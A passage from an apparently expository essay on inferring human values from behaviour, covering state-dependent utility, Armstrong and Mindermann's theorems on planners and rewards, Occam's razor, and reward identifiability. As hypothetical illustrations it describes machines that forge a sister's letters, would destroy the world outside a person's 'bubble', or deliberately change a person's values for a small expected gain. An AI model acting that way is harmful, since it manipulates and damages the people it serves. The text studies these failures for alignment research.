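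Suppose a woman bets on the weather. Under interpretation 1, she gives rain a probability of 0.5, and a unit of money is worth 1 to her in any weather. Under interpretation 2, she gives rain a probability of 0.8, and a unit is worth 0.625 to her in rain and 2.5 in sun, perhaps because there is more to spend money on when it is sunny. A bet that pays one unit if it rains is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to her under interpretation 1 and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 under interpretation 2. A bet that pays one unit if it is sunny is also worth 0.5 under both. The two interpretations therefore predict the same choice between any bets she could make. For example, both predict that she would choose 3 units if it rains over 2 units if it is sunny.

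| | Interpretation 1 | Interpretation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units if it rains, with her own probabilities | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 units if it is sunny, with her own probabilities | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 units if it rains, with a machine that gives rain 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 2 units if it is sunny, with a machine that gives rain 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The woman takes the rain bet under either interpretation. If a machine that bets for her gives rain a probability of 0.5, it takes the rain bet under interpretation 1 and the sun bet under interpretation 2. Its choice depends on the interpretation whenever its probability for rain is between 0.4 and about 0.73. At 0.8, for example, it would bet on rain under both. If interpretation 2 is correct and the machine has the better forecast, the woman has been overestimating the chance of rain, and the machine helps her by switching to the sun bet. If interpretation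 1 is correct, she was already betting well and the switch harms her.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives a short derivation that extends the example to probabilities other than 0.8. Let *p* be the probabilities and *u* the utilities that Savage's theorem attributes to someone who gives every state of the world a nonzero probability. For any other probabilities *q* that are also nonzero in every state, let the utility of a prize *x* in state *s* be *u*(*x*) × *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). The expected utility of every option stays the same, because *q*(*s*) cancels. We could therefore credit the woman with any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1, as long as we adjusted what money is worth to her in each kind of weather.

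Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of dependence on the state, such as preferring an ice cream to an umbrella in the sun and the umbrella to the ice cream in the rain. But they allow the values of all prizes to grow or shrink together from one state to another. Karni, quoted by Baccelli, calls the assumption that this never happens a "convention" without implications for choice. The first step of Ramsey's method depends on the same assumption. The woman is indifferent between one unit if it rains and one unit if it is sunny, so Ramsey's interpreter concludes that she gives rain a probability of one half. Under interpretation 2 she is just as indifferent, but for a different reason.

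Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that many probability functions fit a person's choices, and offer grounds from economic theory for calling one of them her subjective probabilities. Singling one out harms no one if an economist only wants to describe her choices, but it may leave her worse off if a machine uses the matching utilities to place her bets.

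Someone sympathetic to Davidson might reply that the two interpretations are one state of mind in different notation. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a test for this. Two theories of choice are notational variants if we can convert the beliefs and desires in one into those in the other, number by number, without changing any preference. For instance, we can replace each probability *p* with 10 to the power *p*, so that confidence runs from 1 to 10, and multiply where expected utility theory adds. The result looks very different but passes the test, and the utility function stays the same, so an optimizer could take its values from either version.

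The draft concludes that state-dependent utilities describe a different psychology, and the rain example shows why. Interpretation 1 gives rain and sun the same probability and interpretation 2 gives them different ones, so no formula converts the first into the second, as with Ada's two interpretations.

This test is for people who think that beliefs are real states that help to cause preferences. Others, whom the draft calls constructivists, think that probabilities only summarize patterns in preferences, so they would see no difference between the two interpretations. But constructivism doesn't settle where the machine should place the bet, because the two sets of values, each combined with the machine's own forecast, still lead to opposite bets.

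### Beliefs about what is out of reach

The woman's bets concern things she will live to see, but interpretations can also differ about everything beyond a person's reach. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams, 2016) develops an argument of this kind that Lewis had sketched against his own theory. Karl sees some banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end, so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The ordinary explanation is that he believes he lives in a world much like ours and wants to be rich in it. On the bubble interpretation, he is almost certain that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. He does not care which normal world he is in. In a more extreme version, he believes that nothing exists outside his bubble.

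To show that this works for all of Karl's choices, Williams sorts possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if nothing Karl could perceive or directly do would distinguish them. On Jeffrey's theory, the value of an action is the average value of the cells it might lead to, weighted by their probability given the action. Karl's choices therefore depend only on the total probability and average value of each cell. Within a cell, an interpreter can swap the probabilities and values of a normal world and its bubble twin, or move all the probability to the twin. Further evidence never reveals the change, because anything Karl could observe either eliminates a cell or leaves the proportions inside it unchanged.

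Williams remarks that people like us cannot choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over. An optimizer might be able to affect events that far away, or at least events in another country, and this is where the interpretations disagree. Suppose the machine knows that the world is normal but uses the values from the bubble interpretation. Under that interpretation, Karl is indifferent between normal worlds, so the machine has no reason to prefer one in which he is rich to one in which he is poor.

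The machine may also have a reason to do something terrible. Suppose the bubble world in which Karl gets the banknotes is worth 10 to him. If Karl gives normal worlds no credence, an interpreter can assign them any value without changing any predictions. If the interpreter sets that value at 5, the machine would destroy everything outside the bubble if it could, because that would bring about a world worth 10. If the interpreter sets it at 20, the machine would leave the universe alone.

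Hattiangadi and Stefánsson summarize the bubble interpretations more simply, as ones on which a person has very low credence in events outside her immediate surroundings and is indifferent to them. If she still cares about nearby events in the usual way, a machine using this description would sacrifice any number of distant people for a slight improvement in her living room. A more ordinary example of the same mistake involves a woman who sends money to her sister abroad and is happy when cheerful letters arrive. If everything she can do or see fits the theory that she wants the letters rather than her sister's welfare, a machine that accepts this theory might forge the letters because that is cheaper than sending money.

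The argument depends on a theory of rational choice. Williams points out that Lewis's version fails under causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they would bring about and which Lewis himself held. Williams sets out conditions under which a more general version works. Few people would take a bubble interpretation seriously, but it is harder to say which rule of interpretation excludes it.

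### Adding constraints and asking questions

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can do what Lewis and Davidson needed. They are criticizing an argument about the nature of the mind, in which an ideal interpreter knows every physical fact about a person, Karla, but starts with no information about her psychology. They claim that any theorem he relies on will have at least one of three defects. It may leave her beliefs underdetermined, as Jeffrey's does, it may be inapplicable because no real person could satisfy its axioms, or it may need information about her preferences or beliefs that he cannot access.

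Savage's theorem is their main example of a theorem that doesn't apply. It requires Karla to have preferences about acts that produce the same consequence in every possible state of the world. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two such acts are enough, but even one is hard to imagine. Such an act would have to produce the same result whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

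Other theorists fix the probabilities by adding information. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla is more confident in than others, and does not try to derive those facts from her preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. In his example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can offer Karla a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no way to offer her a choice between the two conditionals.

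Underdetermination is the defect that matters for a machine helping someone, because it leaves the machine with several sets of values that recommend different actions. Inaccessible information is a smaller obstacle for the machine than for the ideal interpreter. The machine isn't trying to show that physical facts settle what Karla thinks, so it can ask her how confident she is. People's failure to satisfy the axioms is harder to overcome. The theorems also assume that people plan without error, and planning errors create still more rival interpretations.

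In a 2015 interview with the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams says that the most natural response to such arguments is to look for a missing constraint. An obvious one is that a person's beliefs should be reasonable given her evidence. If the woman who bets on the weather has just read a forecast that gives rain a 50 per cent chance, anyone who favours interpretation 2 has to explain why she thinks the chance is 80 per cent. Lewis had included this constraint, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter can apply it only if he already knows what she takes her evidence to be and what she believed before. This is a good objection to the ideal interpreter, but a helper who can see the forecast on her phone and knows that she usually trusts it already has much of this information.

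Constraints on desire seem to rule out fewer interpretations. We may think it unreasonable for Karl, the man with the seesaw, to care about nothing outside his bubble, but it is quite reasonable to value money more when it is sunny. Williams has proposed choosing the interpretation on which a person responds best to reasons. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that Hattiangadi has argued elsewhere that this still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined. Lewis later proposed favouring interpretations that use more natural properties. Being green, for example, is more natural than being green before noon and blue afterwards. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that this does not help with probabilities, since neither of two rival probability functions need be more natural than the other.

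In the interview, Williams also suggests that the right constraints depend on why we attribute beliefs and desires to people. For example, treating someone as rational lets us offer her reasons and expect her to respond to them. If one of our purposes is to help people, that might justify constraints that prediction alone would not.

The simplest remedy is to use evidence other than choices. The woman can say how likely she thinks rain is, and an answer of 0.5 counts against interpretation 2. Some economists exclude such reports because their method infers everything from choices, but a helper can use them. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne imagines a "Homely Interpreter" who may use anything that ordinary people would consider relevant, including whether someone blushes or sweats. Reports are not conclusive, since someone can always amend an interpretation so that the woman misreports her own confidence,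 just as a magazine might lead Ada to ask for the wrong thing. But the amended interpretation must explain why she would be wrong, and a helper can look for evidence of that explanation.

Choices themselves sometimes reveal more when the person can influence the event. Suppose a woman bets on whether somebody will steal her bicycle. If she would lose from a theft, she locks it, and the probability of theft is 0.5. If she would gain from a theft, she leaves it unlocked, and the probability is 0.8. To reinterpret her as we did in moving from interpretation 1 to interpretation 2, we have to multiply the probability of theft by 1.6 and the probability of no theft by 0.4. In the first case this turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.8 and 0.2. In the second it turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 1.28 and 0.08, which cannot be the probabilities of theft and no theft because they add up to more than 1. The only multipliers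 that work in both cases are 1 and 1, which leave the probabilities unchanged.

Baccelli proves a general result of this kind, assuming that the person gives up nothing extra to influence the event and that how much she values money in each state does not depend on which bet she holds. He finds that choices can also reveal the beliefs of some people who do not maximize expected utility, such as those who consider several probability functions and judge each option by the one least favourable to it. But if someone maximizes expected utility and cannot influence the event, as with the weather, her choices never separate her beliefs from how much she values money in each state.

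Each of these arguments proves that rival interpretations exist by constructing them, but doesn't show how often a machine would adopt the wrong one. A machine that learns from behaviour chooses among the interpretations that fit according to its programmers' assumptions, not at random. If they assume that money is worth the same in all weather, the machine will arrive at interpretation 1 however many bets it observes, and it will be right about everyone for whom the assumption holds. It will arrive at a bubble interpretation only if they have given it some way to represent one.

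Mistakes about how much money is worth to someone seem much more likely than bubbles, especially when health is involved. Suppose someone gives serious illness a probability of 0.1, and money would be worth three times as much to her if she were ill. She will buy the same insurance as someone who gives illness a probability of 0.25 and values money equally whether or not he is ill. A machine that assumes money is always worth the same to her will infer that she gives illness a probability of 0.25. If it uses the correct probability of 0.1, it may cancel insurance that she had good reason to buy.

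## Theorems on separating values from errors

The theorems about bets and insurance assume that people plan without error. Without that assumption, an observer has to work out people's errors as well as their values. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, asks whether a machine could learn both at once and answers, "Not without more assumptions."

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for an observer who already knows a person's whole policy π, including what she does when someone manipulates or coerces her. The observer looks for a planner *p* and a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

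### Any values fit some planner

Let *p* be the planner that turns every reward function into the person's policy π. Then *p*(*R*) = π for any reward function *R*, so *R* fits the person.

That is the whole proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. Its planner describes someone who would behave the same way whatever she valued, so Ada's dessert choices are compatible with her loving cake, hating it, or caring only about the colour of the plates. Her behaviour doesn't restrict the planner much either, because any planner that can produce π produces it from some reward function.

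An observer might hope to do better by treating strange planners as improbable. To judge how well a reward function explains π, he would average over the planners:

*P*(π | *R*) = Σ*p* *P*(π | *R*, *p*) *P*(*p*)

But he can't calculate this without *P*(*p*), the probability he gives each planner before he sees any behaviour. If he thinks that impulses are common and that few people mind getting up from the table, he will favour interpretation A, on which Ada takes the cake by mistake. He can't learn from her desserts whether these assumptions are right. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The comparison is debatable, since what Ada values may be a fact about her, but the proof doesn't depend on the comparison.

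### How badly a cautious machine can do

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem to show that a machine that knows nothing about a person's values achieves little by playing safe. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive unreliable reward signals. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited its sensor. The robot could bake cakes instead, but the signal for baking may be the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a similarly unreliable signal of human values.

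The proof pairs each reward function *R* with its negative, −*R*. It uses the *R* with the widest gap between the best achievable value, *M*, and the worst, *m*. If the machine's policy achieves *V* under *R*, its regret is *M* − *V*. Under −*R*, the best achievable value is −*m* and the policy achieves −*V*, so its regret is *V* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is no less than half of *M* − *m*.

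Suppose the machine now decides what Ada eats as well as where the cake goes. Under interpretation B, in which she makes no errors, cake within reach is worth 9, fruit 6 and cake she has to fetch 4. Fruit seems a sensible compromise, with a regret of 3 under B and 2 under the reverse of B. These add up to 5, the gap between 9 and 4. The two regrets would add up to at least 5 for any other dessert too, so none could bring both below 2.5.

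This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a machine is likely to do so badly. But excluding a few absurd reward functions isn't enough to avoid it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem about the proportion of attainable value that a machine loses, which requires only that the set of possible reward functions be sufficiently varied. In an example with two states, the person values being in one of them, and the machine doesn't know which. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state the person values.

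### Simple interpretations that fit everyone

Most of the planners that make arbitrary values fit a person are contrived, but some are very simple. One simple interpretation is that Ada values nothing and follows a fixed routine. Under this interpretation her reward function is zero everywhere, so an optimizer would score every outcome the same, whether she gets one dessert or another or her house burns down.

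Another interpretation is that Ada values doing exactly what she does. The reward function gives 1 to the action that π selects in each situation and 0 to every other action, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This makes Ada perfectly rational. An optimizer would copy her choices and improve nothing. If it only laid the table, every placement of the cake would earn the same reward, because she scores 1 at either table. Manipulating her would not reduce the reward either, because π includes what she does when someone manipulates her.

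We can also negate both parts of this pair, so that the reward function gives −1 to whatever Ada does and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The predictions remain the same, but an optimizer would prevent Ada from having whatever she would have chosen.

The same reversal works for every pair, including the correct one. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that changes the sign of a reward function before applying *p*, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Suppose B is the correct interpretation of Ada. Reversing it gives −9 to cake within reach, −4 to cake she has to fetch and −6 to fruit, with a planner that always takes the lowest. This correctly predicts that she takes the cake when it is within reach (−9 against −6) and the fruit when the cake is in the kitchen (−6 against −4). But an optimizer picks the highest number, −4,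 and gives her the fetched cake, which she never chooses and which has the lowest value of the three desserts under B.

| Interpretation | Cake within reach | Fruit, with cake within reach | Cake in the kitchen | Fruit, with cake in the kitchen | What the machine serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | Fruit |
| B | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 | Cake within reach |
| She values nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
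| She values doing what she does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | What she would have chosen |
| The same, negated | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | What she would not have chosen |
| B reversed | −9 | −6 | −4 | −6 | Cake from the kitchen |

How much harm the reversed interpretation does depends on how much the machine controls. If the machine only decides where the cake goes, a machine working from reversed B puts it in the kitchen, because Ada will then take fruit, at −6 rather than −9. A machine working from A would do the same, so an observer might see no difference between the two until they also began to choose the dessert.

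These interpretations predict correctly because an opposite mistake in the planner cancels the mistake in the reward function. Suppose *p* and *R* are correct, and let *e* be any error about what each outcome is worth. We can replace *R* with *R* + *e* and *p* with a planner *p*′ that subtracts *e* before applying *p*. Then *p*′(*R* + *e*) = *p*(*R*) = π. If A is correct, B is an example, with *e* equal to 5 for cake within reach and 0 for everything else.

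The error *e* in the attributed values and the planner's compensating error cancel in prediction, but an optimizer given those values maximizes *R* + *e* without that compensation. Predictive accuracy also doesn't limit the size of *e*, because the planner can compensate for any error.

### Watching Ada lay the table

Suppose Ada lays the table herself and puts the cake in the kitchen every evening. This rules out B as it stands but not A, just as a morning request to keep the cake there does.

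But the policy we have to explain now includes laying the table, and every construction above also works for this larger policy. Ada may be following a longer routine and value nothing, or she may value doing exactly these things. Reversing A gives −6 to fruit and −4 to cake. A machine that used these values to choose dessert would serve Ada cake every evening, even though she had made the effort to put it away.

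When an observer knows that someone is perfectly rational, some ambiguity about her values remains. Armstrong and Mindermann write that he can remove much of it by watching her in enough different environments, but that he can't remove ambiguity about errors this way.

Looking at how a person decides may help identify what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker because she wants either his money or his affection. They write two short programs she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program would reveal what she wants, provided its labels mean what they seem to mean. But a brain has no labels, so someone would have to interpret a pattern of neural activity as an estimate of her chance of winning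 before concluding what she wants.

### Whether the simplest interpretation is the right one

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Perhaps a machine could choose among interpretations of a person in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

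If a program outputs *p* and *R*, adding one short instruction, to apply *p* to *R*, makes it output π. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. But we can also turn π into a fitting pair with a short instruction, such as one that makes *p* follow π whatever the reward function is and sets *R* to zero. The interpretation on which Ada values nothing is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest one that fits. The same argument works for the interpretation on which she values doing what she does, and for its negation. Reversing a pair takes only two sign changes, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

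Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c*-reasonable if any of these conversions adds at most *c* to the length of the shortest program. If *K* is complexity in such a language and *p*π is the planner that always produces π, then *K*(*p*π, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c* for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits π. The complexities of (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) also differ by at most *c*.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the correct interpretation of Ada and every other interpretation needs an enormously long program. An interpretation's complexity differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but some choices of languages make that constant arbitrarily large, and there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that *c* should be small in ordinary languages,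 where finding the best of several actions takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. Following a fixed routine takes about as long as running π, so the interpretation on which Ada values nothing scores just as well on this measure. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to the two greedy interpretations by assuming that a planner can inspect the program that computes the reward function.

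Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some bad interpretations are among the simplest, but they only conjecture that the right one is more complex. They support the conjecture by describing how much an interpretation has to specify. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable interpretation of a participant has to specify how strong this effect is for them, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what counts as an error also vary with their culture, and even with the order in which someone asks them questions, which suggests that these judgements contain information that π does not. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to values in thousands of years of studying rationality, though they accept that this isn't a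 proof.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Occam's razor may be enough. The shortest program that produces a person's behaviour may work by applying her real planner to her real values. The interpretation on which she values nothing would then have to contain this program to produce the same behaviour, so it would be slightly longer than the correct interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann's results are consistent with this possibility. Showing that the correct interpretation is complex doesn't refute it either, because the behaviour may be just as complex.

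Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. We could instead suppose that there were no initial conditions and that a single law lists everything that happens. This explanation is nearly as simple as the true one, because we can use the true laws to generate the list. It also has absurd implications about what might have been, such as that nothing would have changed if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Yet most people don't conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

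Armstrong answered that the two problems are different. A physicist with unlimited data and perfect reasoning could solve theirs, but someone dividing a policy into values and errors would still have to choose a division. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need their division, to answer counterfactual questions. Armstrong's argument seems stronger, because physicists can test many such answers by experiment, whereas an experiment on Ada could only reveal π, which the observer already knows.

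In support of the conjecture, Armstrong argued that the correct interpretation lets us calculate how large a person's error is in each situation, so it must be at least about as complex as the shortest program that outputs both her behaviour and her errors. The simple interpretations imply no errors, or the same error at every step, so they avoid this added complexity. Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question, because the shortest description of her behaviour might already contain her errors. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but said the failure so far to find a simple way to extract the errors was evidence against it. The conjecture remains open.

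Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, for a different reason. The simplest account of a brain will probably have many parts, and people will have to argue about which of them a machine should serve and which it should improve on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that reward is only one of the things that produce a preference in human psychology, so a machine that infers a reward function from choices actually recovers the resulting preferences. These preferences also leave out how values depend on one another. For example, Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having flu, but a utility function records only that she values both. If she became immune some other way, a machine that had only the utility function might still arrange for her to be vaccinated.

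Searching for the simplest theory does not rule out the reversed pair, even if Kokotajlo is right about the rest. He suggests that a needless twist always makes a theory a little longer, so the search would avoid it. This assumes we know which pair has the twist. A program that stores penalties and picks the lowest need not be longer than one that stores rewards and picks the highest, and engineers write both kinds. Either could be a few characters shorter, depending on the programming language.

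Perhaps B and reversed B describe the same Ada in different notation. In a discussion under Armstrong's post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a reader called Veedrac again makes the comparison with temperature, pointing out that a scale can give higher numbers to hotter or to colder things. This seems right, and it makes the machine's mistake much like that of the pilot who ended up over the sea. But the machine still needs a way to determine which direction is up. The comparison also doesn't help with A and B, because neither is the other with its signs reversed.

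Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would find any particular set of preferences in us. Veedrac asks whether that would still be true of an observer who fully understood conscious experience and knew what it is like for us to suffer. If such an observer could tell good experiences from bad ones, that would settle the sign of our preferences. The theorems would still hold, because they concern what an observer can infer from behaviour alone.

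### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions. These are premises about what counts as a person's value or error, and the machine cannot get them by observing her. For example, most people think it is a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of a social security number, but not to pay more because the chocolate tastes better. A machine that learned only to predict what people pay would have no reason to treat the two influences differently.

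People often agree about each other's values and errors. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that these assumptions come from empathy. We evolved to understand others by treating them as similar to ourselves, and our own goals developed along with our ability to predict people. Attributing goals to someone therefore helps us predict her, and the goals come to seem as objective as the predictions. Armstrong compares this to explaining lightning by Thor's anger, which comes easily to people but is much more complex than electromagnetism for anything without human feelings. A machine can learn to predict us by other means, so it won't necessarily acquire our assumptions.

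This would explain why people agree, but it wouldn't show that they are right. People also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Davidson's principle of charity, by which an interpreter should treat people as largely rational, is also a normative assumption. It excludes reversed B, on which Ada always takes the worst dessert available. But it also favours B over A, because B attributes no errors to her, and an interpreter who applied it without limit would conclude that everyone is perfectly rational. Armstrong writes that a superintelligent machine could predict human behaviour perfectly and still reach that conclusion, and that it "would not be wrong."

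Excluding the simple bad interpretations one at a time is not enough either. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong remarked that two bits of information would rule out the known ones, but that others almost as bad would fit the new information. By the time someone had excluded them all, he thinks, they would have defined the right interpretation by hand. He also argues that a machine cannot use people's own statements, such as someone's claim that she would be exercising if she were more rational, without an assumption about when such statements are true.

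Leaving the machine uncertain doesn't remove the need for assumptions either, because a small probability on a bad interpretation can determine what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with their machine that can override someone's behaviour, which now gives a probability of 0.01 to the interpretation on which her values really change. Suppose the most it can achieve for her original values is 50. It could instead make her want something easily satisfied, which would achieve 49.8 for her original values, but 100 if the change in her values is genuine. Changing her then has an expected value of 0.99 × 49.8 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.3, which is more than 50, so the machine changes her even though it is 99 per cent confident that this is worse for her.

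### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Researchers have since proposed assumptions that narrow down a person's values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes an upper limit on how much value each person loses through her errors, and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. If we know that Ada loses at most 1 on any evening, we can exclude A, under which she loses 2 whenever she takes the cake, and reversed B, under which she loses 2 or 3. B remains, but so do the interpretations under which she values nothing or values doing what she does, because neither attributes any loss to her. The limit also needs a fixed scale, because halving all the numbers in A would reduce the loss to 1, which the limit allows. And if A is correct, a limit of 1 is too low.

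We could exclude the interpretation on which Ada values doing what she does by requiring that values concern the state of the world rather than her own conduct. But this would not exclude a reward function of zero or a reversed pair. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) involves a similar choice. It defines a measure of how far a system can be seen as pursuing a goal, calculated relative to a known utility function or a set of candidates, so somebody has to decide which goals to consider.

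Another approach is to assume that people learn from their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose average regret shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. An observer who knows only this can work out her preferred action in each state, but in general can't learn anything else about her preferences. A machine that has to choose between gambles needs more information than this.

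The paper obtains stronger guarantees by assuming that Ada is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. She then makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so an observer can infer from her mistakes how much she values the alternatives. But the paper notes that such a person would need to estimate every value perfectly, which is not how human limitations work. If Ada really has the impulse in A, she takes the cake every time it is within reach, and under this assumption the observer would wrongly infer that she values it more than fruit.

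*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and adds a different kind of evidence: behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known. Its method uses this behaviour to train a model to infer rewards. For example, people could play for money in a game where the closest prize is sometimes worth less than one further away. If players often took the closest prize even then, the model could learn to discount choices of things within easy reach, and might favour A over B when it observed Ada. That inference assumes that people who reach for a nearby cake are making the same mistake as people who reach for a nearby prize. If Ada just dislikes getting up from the table, the model will correct for an error that she doesn't make.

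## Theorems on moving inferred values to new situations

Suppose a machine has the right assumptions about a person's errors and an exact model of her planner. The planner might always take the best available action, or it might take better actions more often, in proportions the machine can calculate. The theorems about unknown planners no longer apply. Reversed B, for example, is ruled out because it needs a planner that takes the worst dessert, and Ada's planner does not do that. But several reward functions can still produce the same behaviour through the same planner, and the machine has to optimize one of them.

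### Ambiguity and tolerance

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a general test of whether it matters which of the equally predictive reward functions an observer picks. They treat a data source as a function *f* that turns a person's true reward function into data. If the data are a record of her behaviour, *f*(*R*) is the policy she follows when her reward function is *R*. With unlimited data an observer learns *f*(*R*) exactly, but he can't distinguish *R* from any other reward function that produces the same data. The data source's ambiguity is this grouping of reward functions into classes he can't tell apart.

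A use of the reward function is a second function, *g*. If a machine wants the best policy for some environment, *g*(*R*) is that policy. Two reward functions with the same *g* are interchangeable for this use, so the use tolerates the difference between them. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when, for every pair of reward functions,

*f*(*R*1) = *f*(*R*2) implies *g*(*R*1) = *g*(*R*2).

Each class of reward functions that the data can't separate then fits inside a class that the use treats alike.

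On this definition, whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on the use. If the data determine a person's values up to a positive affine transformation, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for a machine that chooses gambles for her, but not for one that adds her values to her neighbour's. If the use is to predict the same behaviour that the data record, *g* is the same function as *f*, so the condition holds whatever the data are.

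### Using the values where the machine learned them

Skalse and colleagues' first result is that most of the usual data sources pass the test when the goal is an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. These sources include behaviour that is always optimal, behaviour that errs in either of two standard ways, exact scores for whole episodes, and error-prone comparisons between episodes.

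Suppose a woman chooses every week between going home, which is worth 0 to her, and ordering a restaurant's surprise menu, which brings fish or meat with equal chance. Fish is worth 5 to her and meat is worth −3, so the menu is worth 1 on average. If she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she takes better actions more often but not always, she orders the menu in about 73 per cent of weeks. A machine that observes this can calculate that the menu is worth 1 more than going home, and will order it for her every week. This improves on her choices and does not require the value of either dish. Ada's machine could not safely improve on her choices, because it lacked information about whether Ada took the cake by mistake.

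Noiseless comparisons between episodes are the exception. If the woman compares single evenings without ever making a mistake, she ranks fish above going home and going home above meat. This order fits her true values, but it also fits values of 2 for fish and −3 for meat, under which the menu is worth −0.5 and she should go home. If she made Boltzmann-rational mistakes, an observer could tell the two apart, because she would choose fish over going home 99 per cent of the time under her true values and 88 per cent under the alternative. Comparisons with the right kind of mistakes therefore provide more information than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on having unlimited data.

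Longer comparisons can supply some of the missing information. If the woman compares two dinners, fish one week and meat the next, with two evenings at home, and weights both weeks equally, she prefers the dinners under the first set of values (5 − 3 = 2) and the evenings at home under the second (2 − 3 = −1). How much we can learn from a noiseless order depends on which episodes the environment allows.

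### When actions have different results

Here, ordering the menu is action *a*, going home is action *b*, fish is *x* and meat is *y*. The woman's true values are those in reward 2. A machine that has watched her order the menu cannot distinguish them from the values in reward 1, under which she likes both dishes equally.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* (fish) | 1 | 5 |
| *y* (meat) | 1 | −3 |
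| *b* (going home) | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, when it leads to *x* or *y* with equal chance | 1 | 1 |
| *a*, when it always leads to *y* | 1 | −3 |
| Most it is worth giving up to have *x* instead of *y* | 0 | 8 |

Both reward functions predict that she will choose *a*, and an optimizer that orders for her will also choose *a* under either one. If the kitchen runs out of fish for good, *a* will always lead to *y*, but the woman's reward function and the machine's evidence will stay the same. Reward 1 will still favour *a*, by 1 to 0, while reward 2 will favour *b*, by 0 to −3.

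Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that such cases can arise whenever an environment's dynamics change, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each resulting state. For any action whose probabilities have changed, and any number, some reward function gives the action that number as its expected reward in the new environment and still has the same expected reward as the true reward function for every action in the old environment. A single reward function can do this for all the changed actions at once, with a different number for each.

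The proof for the restaurant takes two equations. Let *p* be the new probability of fish, and let *L* be any number we like. We need values *r* for the two dishes such that

0.5 *r*(*x*) + 0.5 *r*(*y*) = 1

*p* *r*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *r*(*y*) = *L*.

These equations have a solution whenever *p* is not 0.5. For example, if *p* is 0 and *L* is −3, the solution is a reward of 2. The same reasoning works with more than two outcomes, because two different probability distributions always give independent equations.

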